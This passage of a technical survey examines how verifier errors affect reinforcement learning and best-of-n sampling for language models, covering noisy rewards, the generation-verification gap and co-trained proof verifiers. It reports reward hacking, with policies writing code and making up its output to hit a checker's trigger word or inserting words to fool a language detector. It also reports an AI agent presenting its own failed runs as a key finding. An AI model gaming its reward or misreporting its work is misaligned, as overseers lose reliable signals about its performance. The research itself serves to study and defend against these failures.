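Suppose that a share $p$ of the policy's rollouts is correct. The verifier accepts correct rollouts at the true positive rate (TPR) and wrong ones at the false positive rate (FPR), and each accepted rollout earns a reward of 1. The expected reward is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot p + \text{FPR}\,(1-p) = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,p$$

Only the second term changes as the policy improves. Its coefficient, TPR − FPR, is called Youden's index, $J$. A perfect verifier has a $J$ of 1. If a verifier accepts 90% of correct rollouts and 20% of wrong ones, $J$ is 0.7, and a gain in accuracy raises the expected reward by 70% as much as it would with a perfect verifier. If $J$ is zero, the verdicts carry no information about correctness. If $J$ is negative, wrong answers earn more on average than correct ones, so training makes the policy worse.

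*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to GRPO. On average, a correct rollout's advantage exceeds a wrong one's by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the paper's theory, random errors slow learning if $J$ is positive, but they don't change the policy's final accuracy. With a KL penalty, the policy instead settles where the penalty balances the reward signal, so a lower $J$ means lower final accuracy however long training lasts.

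They tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly changing the unit tests' verdicts. The policy solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table shows its accuracy after 1,410 steps without a KL penalty, averaged over five runs.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
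| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2 |

Training helped when $J$ was positive, had almost no effect when it was zero, and destroyed the policy's ability when it was slightly negative. The runs were too short to show whether the policies trained on noisy rewards would have caught up.

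### Why false positives matter more on hard problems

Suppose a policy solves a problem 2% of the time, and the verifier has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. Of 1,000 rollouts, 20 are correct, and the verifier accepts 19 of them along with 49 of the 980 wrong ones. Only 19 of the 68 rewarded rollouts, about 28%, are correct. If the policy solved the problem half the time, the figure would be 95%.

$J$ is 0.9 in both cases, but $\sigma$ differs. The next table compares three verifiers with a $J$ of 0.9. For large groups of rollouts, it gives the advantage gap between correct and wrong rollouts as a percentage of the gap with a perfect verifier.

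| Verifier | 2% of rollouts correct | 50% correct | 98% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 5% of correct, accepts 5% of wrong | 50 | 90 | 50 |
| Rejects 10% of correct, accepts no wrong | 95 | 90 | 39 |
| Rejects no correct, accepts 10% of wrong | 39 | 90 | 95 |

On hard problems, wrong rollouts are so common that even a low false positive rate produces more false successes than real ones. With groups of 16 rollouts and a 2% success rate, 72% of groups contain no correct rollout. A perfect verifier would give every rollout in these groups a zero, so they would have no effect on the policy. With a 5% false positive rate, 56% of these groups contain at least one rewarded mistake, which the update reinforces.

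False negatives on hard problems mainly waste rollouts. If the verifier rejects 10% of correct answers, the policy needs about 11% more rollouts to get the same number of rewards for correct answers. False negatives do more harm on easy problems, where most of the rejected answers may be correct and the update makes the policy less likely to produce them. In the experiment above, the policy initially failed most of the problems, which may explain why false positives did more harm than false negatives at a $J$ of 0.3.

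### When errors depend on the answer

The model covers only random errors, which don't depend on what an answer contains. Verifiers also make systematic errors, and the false positive rate rises as the policy learns to exploit them.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 policy and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy. With an exact checker, the policies' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Random errors in the checker slowed learning but mostly had little effect on final accuracy. The researchers then made the checker accept any answer that contained a certain word.

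When the word was "Certainly", the policy learned to start its answers with it but still did most of the sums correctly. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write code and make up its output, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with the exact checker.

The random-error model cannot explain this collapse, because the altered checker still accepted every correct answer and so $J$ could never fall below zero. An answer containing the word "python" always earned a reward, while other answers at first earned one only about a fifth of the time. Training therefore favoured code, even though answers written as code were nearly always wrong.

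Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depends mainly on how often the policy produces the trigger before training and whether answers containing it tend to be better or worse than average. Common triggers lead to collapse if they accompany bad answers and to a plateau if they accompany good ones. A rare trigger that accompanies bad answers tends to disappear because the correct part of the reward discourages it.

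The verifier's error rate at the start of training poorly predicted the quality of the final policy. Training plateaued when the verifier accepted answers close to the right value. Accepting close answers only above the right value, or only below it, halved the range of accepted errors but produced worse policies, probably because they learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Even extreme false negatives did less damage than false positives. One checker rejected every answer in English, which at first included nearly all the correct ones. The Qwen policy learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo policy learned to insert repeated words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both policies then got better at the sums.

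Occasional use of an exact checker can limit the harm from false positives. When one was used at every tenth step, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing the "python" collapse required one at every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Why studies disagree about harmless noise

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on 374 short Python problems. They chose groups of rollouts at random and reversed the test results for every rollout in those groups. When they reversed up to 20% of groups, the average validation reward late in training was within one point of the 0.890 reached without noise. At 30%, it was about two points below 0.890. These estimates are uncertain, and the 95% interval at 20% runs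 from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Reversing all the rewards in a group is a mild kind of noise. It flips the sign of every advantage in the group, so if this happens with probability $\varepsilon$, the average update is $(1-2\varepsilon)$ times the correct one, ignoring clipping and formatting penalties. At a rate of 10%, reversing the rewards of individual rollouts lowered the best validation reward from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing whole groups lowered it to 0.891. One likely reason for the difference is that many groups contain only correct answers. Reversing all the rewards in such a group leaves them equal, so the group still has no effect on the update, but reversing one of them makes the update lower the probability of a correct answer.

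Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with AI judges that predicted whether each program would pass. The policy's reward, measured by running the tests, peaked at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and at 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller judge, the measured reward then fell while the judge's scores rose. Both judges had recall above 90%, but the smaller one had lower precision. They did only one run with each judge.

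In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) studied wrong reference answers and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems, using the model's own mistakes as the wrong reference answers. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Earlier work had reported smaller losses from a similar dataset, but at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in that dataset were right.

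Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and corrected 372. Across five base models, policies trained on the original examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones.

Gupta and Joshi argue that the two sets of results are compatible because they concern different kinds of noise. Plesner and colleagues drew new noise each time a problem came up, so the correct signal still outweighed the noise over many updates. With a wrong answer key, the verifier rejects the correct answer and rewards the same mistake every time. $J$ is negative for that question whenever the policy makes that mistake.

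How much noise is harmless also depends on the policy. Lv and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi summarise, reversed the rewards for all answers to some questions. With 40% of questions affected, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 policy collapsed with 30% affected, although the random-error model predicts only slower learning at that level, where $J$ is 0.4.

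### Gains from meaningless rewards

Some policies improve even when the rewards are unrelated to their answers. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

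Researchers disagree about the cause. GRPO's clipping rule may strengthen useful habits that the model already has, such as reasoning in code. Qwen may also have seen the MATH-500 benchmark before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. But other model families have reportedly improved too, and a third explanation is that stronger models benefit more.

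These gains can make a noisy verifier look better than it is. Suppose a verifier that makes some errors raised the same model's accuracy by 25 points. That is 86% of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards. But random rewards give 21.4 points, so the verifier supplies 3.6 of the 7.7 points that depend on correct rewards, or 47%. Experiments on noise therefore need to compare against meaningless rewards, test several model families and use benchmarks newer than the models. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that train a policy use a Qwen model.

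Zhu and Kang found that a policy trained with entirely wrong answer keys did no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. The policy therefore seems to have learned nothing useful from the wrong keys beyond the format.

### How many extra samples a noisy score costs

Verifier errors also limit best-of-n sampling. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, calculate the cost when an answer's true quality $G$ and its score $P$ both follow a standard bell curve and have correlation $\rho$. Quality can then be written as

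$$G = \rho P + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z$$

where $Z$ is noise that is independent of the score. Choosing the answer with the highest score doesn't favour any particular value of $Z$, so the noise averages to zero. The expected quality of the chosen answer is therefore $\rho$ times the expected highest score, which for large $N$ is about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. To match a perfect verifier with $N$ samples, an imperfect one needs $N'$ samples such that

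$$\rho\sqrt{2\ln N'} = \sqrt{2\ln N}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N' = N^{1/\rho^2}$$

With a correlation of 0.7, matching a perfect verifier's best of 16 would take about 100 samples, using the exact expected maximum. The approximation gives roughly 290 because it is poor for small $N$. More samples always help in this model because the verifier's errors are pure noise.

The researchers tested the result on real programs. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote at least 32 solutions to each of a set of short Python problems, and two judges, Haiku 4.5 itself and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them without running them. The researchers then compared each judge's choice with the best available program by their test results. Haiku 4.5's choice achieved 83.5% of the best program's result when it picked from two programs and 72.9% when it picked from 32. Sonnet 4.6's figures were 85.5% and 82.1%, a drop small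 enough to be due to chance.

The formula predicted these results badly. Haiku's scores had a linear correlation of only about 0.12 with the test results, which implies far worse choices than Haiku made. The scores were coarse and bunched together, which lowers the linear correlation, but selection depends only on their order. A rank-based version of the formula had a median error of 4.1%. In an artificial programming task, the original formula overestimated the verifier's performance. With 4,096 candidates, a verifier with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 32% of a perfect verifier's result.

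### The ceiling on resampling

If a verifier only passes or fails answers, drawing more answers eventually stops helping. Suppose a system keeps drawing answers to a problem until one passes. The chance that the accepted answer is correct equals the share of passing answers that are correct. In the hard-problem example, that is 28%, however many answers the system draws.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this ceiling on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. It used the original unit tests as the verifier and much larger test suites as the gold reference. Programs that passed the original tests were more likely to fail the larger ones if they came from weaker models. As a result, some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

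They then assigned a penalty to each wrong program that was accepted. Problems that a model hasn't solved after several attempts tend to be hard for it, so a program that passes on a later attempt is more likely to be wrong. The best number of attempts was often below 10, even with no penalty for making more attempts. For some weak models, it was zero if the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the benefit of a correct one.

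The ceiling on MBPP may be higher than these measurements suggest. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 audit of MBPP programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger ones. The audit found that only about half of these programs were actually wrong.

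## Does the ability to verify keep pace with the ability to generate?

The ability to verify does not automatically keep pace with the ability to generate. Models can often recognise a right answer that they could not have produced, and on olympiad proofs fairly small models judge almost as accurately as the best ones. But the advantage of verifying over generating depends on the task and is close to zero on some. A fixed verifier also tends to become less useful as the policy improves.

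### Why checking looks easier

Anyone can confirm in a minute that a completed sudoku follows the rules, even if solving it took an hour. If language models have the same advantage, a model could supervise a policy as capable as itself, or even a more capable one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds of gap between generating and verifying:

- **Computational.** Finding a solution takes a long search, while checking it takes a short procedure, as in sudoku.
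- **Factual.** Recognising a fact is easier than recalling it. A model may correctly confirm that Paris is the capital of France but give the wrong answer when asked to name the capital.
- **Aesthetic.** Readers can recognise great prose without being able to write it.

The computational gap is related to the P versus NP problem. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check efficiently. Most computer scientists believe that the two differ, though nobody has proved it. But even a proof that they differ would have little bearing on most of what AI judges grade, such as short stories, because no exact procedure exists for checking such work, as one does for every problem in NP. A mathematical proof written in ordinary prose can also be hard to check, because it leaves out steps that can be as hard to fill in as they were to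 find.

Checking can also require a search, because a judge has to rule out flaws throughout an argument before accepting it. Confirming a flaw is much easier once someone has pointed it out. P versus NP concerns the best possible program for a problem, whereas a trained language model may fail at checks that a ten-line program does instantly.

### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the generation-verification gap a definition that researchers can measure. A generator $f$ answers a set of prompts with average accuracy $A(f)$. A verifier $g$ scores the answers, and the system filters or reweights them by those scores, which gives a new accuracy $A(f_g)$. The gap is the improvement:

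$$\text{gap}(f, g) = A(f_g) - A(f)$$

The generator and the verifier can be the same model. A generator that is already 99% accurate can gain only one point, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each prompt $x$ by the room for improvement and then averages over prompts:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}}(f, g) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{A_x(f_g) - A_x(f)}{1 - A_x(f)}\right]$$

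Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. A weak generator gives 100 answers to a prompt, and 40 are correct. The verifier accepts 36 of the correct answers and 24 of the 60 wrong ones, so 60% of the accepted answers are correct. The table compares this with a strong generator that gets 90 of 100 right.

| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before filtering | 40% | 90% |
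| Correct after filtering | 60% | 95% |
| Gap | 20 points | 5 points |
| Relative gap | 33% | 53% |

The verifier has the same error rates in both columns, yet the strong generator has a smaller gap and a larger relative gap. For one prompt and a verifier that only accepts or rejects, the relative gap equals $Jp/a$, where $J$ is Youden's index from the previous section, $p$ is the share of answers that are correct and $a$ is the share that the verifier accepts. Both measures therefore depend on how good the generator is, as well as on the verifier.

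### Base models in 2024

Song and colleagues tested base models, which are trained only to predict text, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers to each maths problem and judged every answer once. With nearly every verification method, the smallest models, such as the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2, gained nothing from judging their own answers, even though they solved some of the problems.

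In larger models, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used in pretraining, at least when the model reasoned in writing before giving a score from 1 to 10. Song and colleagues conjecture that the relative gap grows in proportion to the logarithm of that computation, at a rate that differs between model families. The plain gap showed no such trend. As the example above shows, a relative gap can grow just because larger models solve more problems, so this result alone doesn't prove that they verify better.

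Song and colleagues got better evidence by changing only one of the two models at a time. With the generator fixed, the gap rose as the verifier got larger, so larger models did verify better. The gap fell when they kept the same verifier and made the generator larger. They attribute the fall to larger generators making errors that are harder to detect. It may also be partly because a better generator leaves less room for improvement.

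The intuition was less reliable on two other tasks. On trivia questions, the largest Qwen2 model, with 72 billion parameters, answered 41% correctly, but filtering changed accuracy by less than a percentage point at every model size. On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, where checking should be easy, filtering didn't help Qwen2 models of up to 7 billion parameters, but it raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 9% to 26%. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models had seen maths being checked in their training data but not sudoku.

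They also repeatedly trained Qwen1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on answers the models themselves had approved. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. After these rounds, a model was more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts but less likely to solve it in many. One possible reason is that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and gradually stopped giving them. Some of the early improvement in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models came from learning to put answers in the required format, not from verification.

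### Judging proofs in 2026

Newer models reason far better than those base models, and mathematical proofs are a harder test of whether judging has kept up. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four open models of 20 to 122 billion parameters as judges of olympiad-level proofs that human experts had graded. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, ranged only from 76.6% for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

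The prompt could matter more than the choice of model. A strict prompt that required step-by-step grading lowered GPT-5.2's score by about 27 points because it led the judge to reject many correct proofs. The smaller models also changed their verdicts more often when they judged the same proof again. Their main weakness was accepting flawed proofs, which they did 13.3 percentage points more often on average than the frontier models. Sometimes they repeated the flawed reasoning and approved it, and sometimes they supplied a missing argument themselves and gave the proof credit for it.

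Naik and colleagues argue that the smaller models already have most of the necessary ability but that ordinary prompts don't bring it out. They had a coding agent search for better prompts, and it found 12 that together led GPT-OSS-120B to identify the error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs. One of them asks the judge to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair is substantial. On their own, these prompts rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. A second search produced a set of eight prompts that calls the model 12 times per proof and accepts the proof if at least eight calls approve. This raised the Qwen3.5 model's balanced accuracy on one dataset from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the level of the frontier models.

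These results suggest that the ability to judge proofs varies less between models than the ability to write them, but Naik and colleagues did not measure how well the same models solve the problems. A direct test, which nobody seems to have published, would measure both abilities on the same tasks across several generations of models.

Balanced accuracy can also make a judge look more useful than it is. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) considers the search for new scientific results, where valid solutions are rare. If two solutions in 100 are valid, a judge that rejects everything is 98% accurate but finds neither of them. The paper therefore proposes to limit how many valid solutions a judge may reject and measure how many invalid ones it removes within that limit.

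By this standard, GPT-OSS-120B does much worse. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports the percentage of flawed proofs the model caught while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. The researchers deliberately chose a weak model to imitate problems too hard for a judge to grade reliably. The OSVerify method separates proposing an error from validating it.

| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
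|---|---|---|---|
| One judgment | 0 | 54.4 | 0 |
| Vote of 16 judgments | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| OSVerify, validator trained by reinforcement learning | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |

On two of the three test sets, a single judgment could keep wrongful rejections of valid proofs within the 5% limit only by accepting every proof. OSVerify did much better than voting with the same number of tokens, which fits the idea that confirming a proposed flaw is easier than ruling out all flaws. Training the validator helped most on Putnam100 and added only 4.3 points on FirstProof-Eval, whose problems the researchers kept out of the training data. The test sets are small, so one unusual proof could change these figures a lot. FirstProof-Eval, for example, has 35 valid proofs, so the limit allows only one wrongful rejection.

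### Facts are recognised before they are recalled

Davidson and colleagues traced the gap for facts to the training process. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on sentences stating them, with no questions in the training data. After each pass through the data, they asked the models to produce each fact, to confirm it and to reject a false version.

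All the models learned to verify the invented facts before they could produce them. The gap between the two abilities usually closed with more training, although it persisted in one of the smaller models. The training loss did not show when the gap opened or closed. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the invented ones collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and settled at a higher level. That level was higher in larger models.

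Updating a fact caused a different problem. After training on a new answer, the models gave it instead of the old one, but they still confirmed both as correct. Nothing in the training data indicated that the old answer was now wrong. An AI judge with this flaw that graded answers from memory would reward both, so the policy would get no signal to prefer the current one.

The same patterns appeared in frontier models. Davidson and colleagues tested these models on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, which differ greatly in how much people have written about them. Models could neither produce nor verify the facts that people had written little about. They could verify but not produce facts with more written about them, and could do both for those with the most. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time, accepted the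 right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If it checked both a right and a wrong score for the same game, it would accept only the right one 70% of the time, only the wrong one 2.4% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time.

Such comparisons make verification look somewhat easier than it is, because a judge that guesses is right half the time, while a guess at a basketball score is almost never right. More reasoning did not close the gap, and distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, widened it. The distilled models lost more of their ability to reject false statements than of their ability to accept true ones, which is a problem if they are used as low-cost judges.

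These findings seem to contradict the 2024 experiments, which found no gap on trivia, but the wrong answers in the two tests came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues supplied the false statements, while Song and colleagues had each model judge answers it had just given. A model is less likely to reject its own wrong answers because they are the ones it already rates as plausible. Song and colleagues' test is closer to a policy that grades its own rollouts.

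### Taste and self-preference

The evidence on aesthetic gaps is thinner because there is no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The benchmark contains 92 pairs on which experienced researchers expressed strong preferences after discussing their disagreements. Human researchers agree with its labels an estimated 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the model's score is barely distinguishable from guessing. A model may be able to write plausible proposals without being able to tell which are worth pursuing.

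Judges may also favour their own work. In the 2024 experiments, every model's most common score for its own answers was 10 out of 10. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of these tests, in which GPT-6 Astra failed to notice a mistake in its own experiment. It had set the token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

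According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse. However, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) questions how researchers measure the bias. A judge that prefers its own wrong answer may be repeating the mistake it made when answering, and might equally prefer another model's answer with the same mistake. A judge may also prefer its own answer because that answer is better. The Epoch result is less open to this second objection because the human work was better.

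How self-preference affects training depends on the form it takes. If a judge overrates all of a policy's answers by the same amount, GRPO is unaffected, because it uses only the differences between scores within a group. But if the judge gives higher scores to answers that are more typical of its own writing, a policy that grades itself will produce steadily more typical answers. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that policies and evaluators may adapt to each other while performance on independent measures stagnates or declines.

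### Policies that outgrow their judges

Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch. The clearest example is a verifier in Gupta and Joshi's survey that missed most of a strong generator's errors. It is the clearest because the verifier's detection rates are measured only on wrong answers, so they don't depend on how many answers the generator got right.

Adding judges may not help if they miss the same errors. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) examined 11,015 wrong answers that a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model gave to MATH-500 problems. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. The judges' accuracy also varied with problem difficulty, so their average accuracy is a poor guide to their accuracy on hard problems.

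For agents, choosing a correct attempt already lags behind producing one. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) pooled attempts from every system on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. At least one attempt succeeded on 98.9% of the tasks, so a perfect verifier could have solved nearly the whole benchmark by choosing among these attempts. Ordinary AI judges, however, gave competing attempts equal scores 27% of the time.

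In three experiments that varied the size of the policy, a larger policy did not consistently exploit a fixed judge sooner or more severely.

| Experiment | Policy parameters (billions) | Source of the reward | Effect of a larger policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2 and 6 | Scalar reward model | Gold score peaked at almost the same KL |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | 7, 14 and 32 | GPT-4o-mini with rubrics | Share of false new credit rose about equally |
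| Raychev and colleagues | 0.6 to 8 | 4-billion-parameter judge comparing stories | Gold rating peaked after fewer training steps |

The two results on when quality peaks are hard to compare because one is measured in KL and the other in training steps. Mahmoud and colleagues instead measured the share of newly earned credit that was false, which can stay the same even if a larger policy earns both true and false credit faster.

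The type of reward may matter too. A rubric lists what earns credit, which limits what even a very capable policy can gain by exploiting the judge. A judge that only picks the better of two stories sets no such limit, so a more capable policy may find more ways to exploit it. Another possible explanation is the policy's size relative to the judge's. In the creative-writing experiment, the policy that peaked first was twice the size of its judge, and the two that had barely declined by the end were smaller than theirs. The rubric experiment can't test this because OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o-mini.

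None of the three experiments covers enough sizes and runs to be strong evidence about policy size. The evidence about the verifier is more consistent, since a larger or stronger verifier generally helped in all three.

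## Can a verifier be improved alongside the policy it trains?

A verifier can improve alongside the policy it trains, and in some experiments this has prevented the decline that a fixed verifier causes. But the best-documented systems all rely on evidence from outside the policy and verifier, such as expert grades or an answer key. None of these systems has a reported run without that evidence, so nobody knows how little would be enough.

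### Training a verifier to find real faults

The most complete example is a training loop in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) for olympiad-level proofs written in ordinary prose, which no answer key can grade. The loop trains a verifier, uses it to train a proof writer, and then uses the new proofs to train a better verifier.

The DeepSeek team collected 17,503 problems from an online archive of competitions and had an earlier model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with small errors or missing details, and 0 to a fatally flawed one. The team used GRPO to train the verifier to list a proof's faults and predict the mathematicians' score. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the gap between the predicted and actual scores, so predicting 0.5 for a proof scored 0 earned 0.5.

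A verifier can earn this reward by giving the right score for the wrong reason. Suppose an expert gives 0 to a proof about all whole numbers because it covers only the even ones. A verifier that gives it 0 for an algebra mistake that isn't there earns as much as one that identifies the missing case.

Shao and colleagues addressed this with meta-verification, in which a second model checks whether the faults are real and justify the score. Mathematicians graded a set of the verifier's written analyses, and the meta-verifier learned from those grades. Its mark $R_{\text{meta}}$ then became a factor in the verifier's reward:

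$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (1 - |s' - s|) \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

Here $s$ is the expert's score, $s'$ is the verifier's, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. The verifier that reported a nonexistent algebra mistake now receives zero reward if the meta-verifier correctly identifies the algebra as valid.

With this change, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its accuracy in predicting expert scores stayed the same. However, the quality marks came from the meta-verifier, and were also part of the training reward. The rise is therefore a gain in proxy reward and doesn't measure how many invented faults a mathematician would still find.

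### Rewarding the proof writer for honesty

The proof writer began as a copy of the trained verifier. Even so, when the researchers asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made honest self-assessment part of the reward. The policy writes a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score $s'$. The verifier then scores the proof ($s$) and marks the self-assessment:

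$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

A badly formatted response earns nothing. The table shows the most that a well-formatted response can earn.

| Verifier's score | Policy's own score | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

If the policy's proof scores 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, claiming success adds at most $0.24p$ to the expected reward and admitting failure adds at most $0.24(1-p)$. Admitting failure is therefore the better choice whenever $p$ is below one half.

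The honesty term also lets GRPO learn from problems that the policy can't solve. If all eight proofs in a group fail and the policy marks only one of them as failed, that proof gets a reward of 0.24 and the others get 0. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, that proof's advantage is +2.65, the same as for a single correct answer among eight.

But the standard for honesty here is the verifier's judgment, so the policy learns to predict what the verifier will flag. An output with a flaw that both miss still earns the full reward.

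### Keeping the verifier ahead

As the proof writer improves, its remaining mistakes get harder to spot in one reading. The team dealt with this by spending much more computation on labelling each new proof than the verifier would spend on scoring it:

1. The verifier analyses the proof $n$ times independently.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the system runs $m$ meta-verifications. The analysis counts as valid if a majority confirm its findings.
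3. If at least $k$ of the analyses that gave the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis reports a fault that survives this check, the label is 1.
5. The system discards any other proof or sends it to an expert.

Training on the new labels then teaches the verifier to do in one reading what previously took many. This works because confirming a fault is easier than finding it, as results from other proof-checking systems also suggest.

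A hypothetical example shows why both steps are necessary. Suppose one analysis has a 10% chance of finding the flaw in a bad proof and a 5% chance of raising a false objection to a sound one. With 32 analyses, at least one finds the flaw 97% of the time, but 81% of sound proofs receive at least one false objection. Now suppose a majority of five meta-verifications must confirm each objection, each meta-verification is right 80% of the time, and one confirmed objection is enough to mark a proof down. The system then marks down 96% of bad proofs and only 9% of sound ones.

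As with voting, extra analyses don't help with a kind of mistake the verifier never notices. The system then labels the flawed proof as correct, and retraining teaches the verifier to accept such proofs with more confidence. Human labels are the main protection against this, but in the last two rounds automatic labels replaced them entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks, but they don't give an agreement rate.

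### Which results humans graded

A system that grades its own proofs can appear to improve by learning to exploit its grader, so human-graded results are the most informative. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO) are for school pupils, and the Putnam competition is for North American undergraduates.

| Test | Problems | Result | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
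| IMO 2025 | 6 | 5 solved | Experts |
| CMO 2024 | 6 | 4 solved, partial credit on another | Experts |
| Putnam 2024 | 12 | 118 of 120 points | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench | 60 | Ahead of Google's IMO gold-medal system on the easier half, but not the harder half | Experts |
| School-competition problems | 91 | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its own verifier |
| IMO 2024 shortlist | 31 | Scores rose with repeated revision | Its own verifier |

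The best human score on that Putnam paper was 90. In the three competitions, the model wrote and revised many proofs for each problem and checked each proof 64 times. Every proof that fully solved a problem passed all 64 checks. When the model didn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proofs. Its judgments on these 24 problems therefore largely matched the experts', which is good evidence that training had not merely taught it to fool its verifier.

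The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is weaker evidence. Only DeepSeek's model had trained on this verifier's scores, so the test favoured it. The team did not report a run with a frozen verifier, so it is unclear how much of the success came from retraining the verifier.

A successor, *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), bases the reward more directly on expert judgment. It describes a 35-billion-parameter verifier trained with rewards from a meta-verifier, which compares each of the verifier's analyses with an expert's assessment of the same proof. The verifier accepts a proof only if all eight of its checks accept it, the pessimistic rule described earlier. It achieved an F1 score of 82.1 on held-out proofs, well above GPT-5.5's score.

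### Training both models on an answer key

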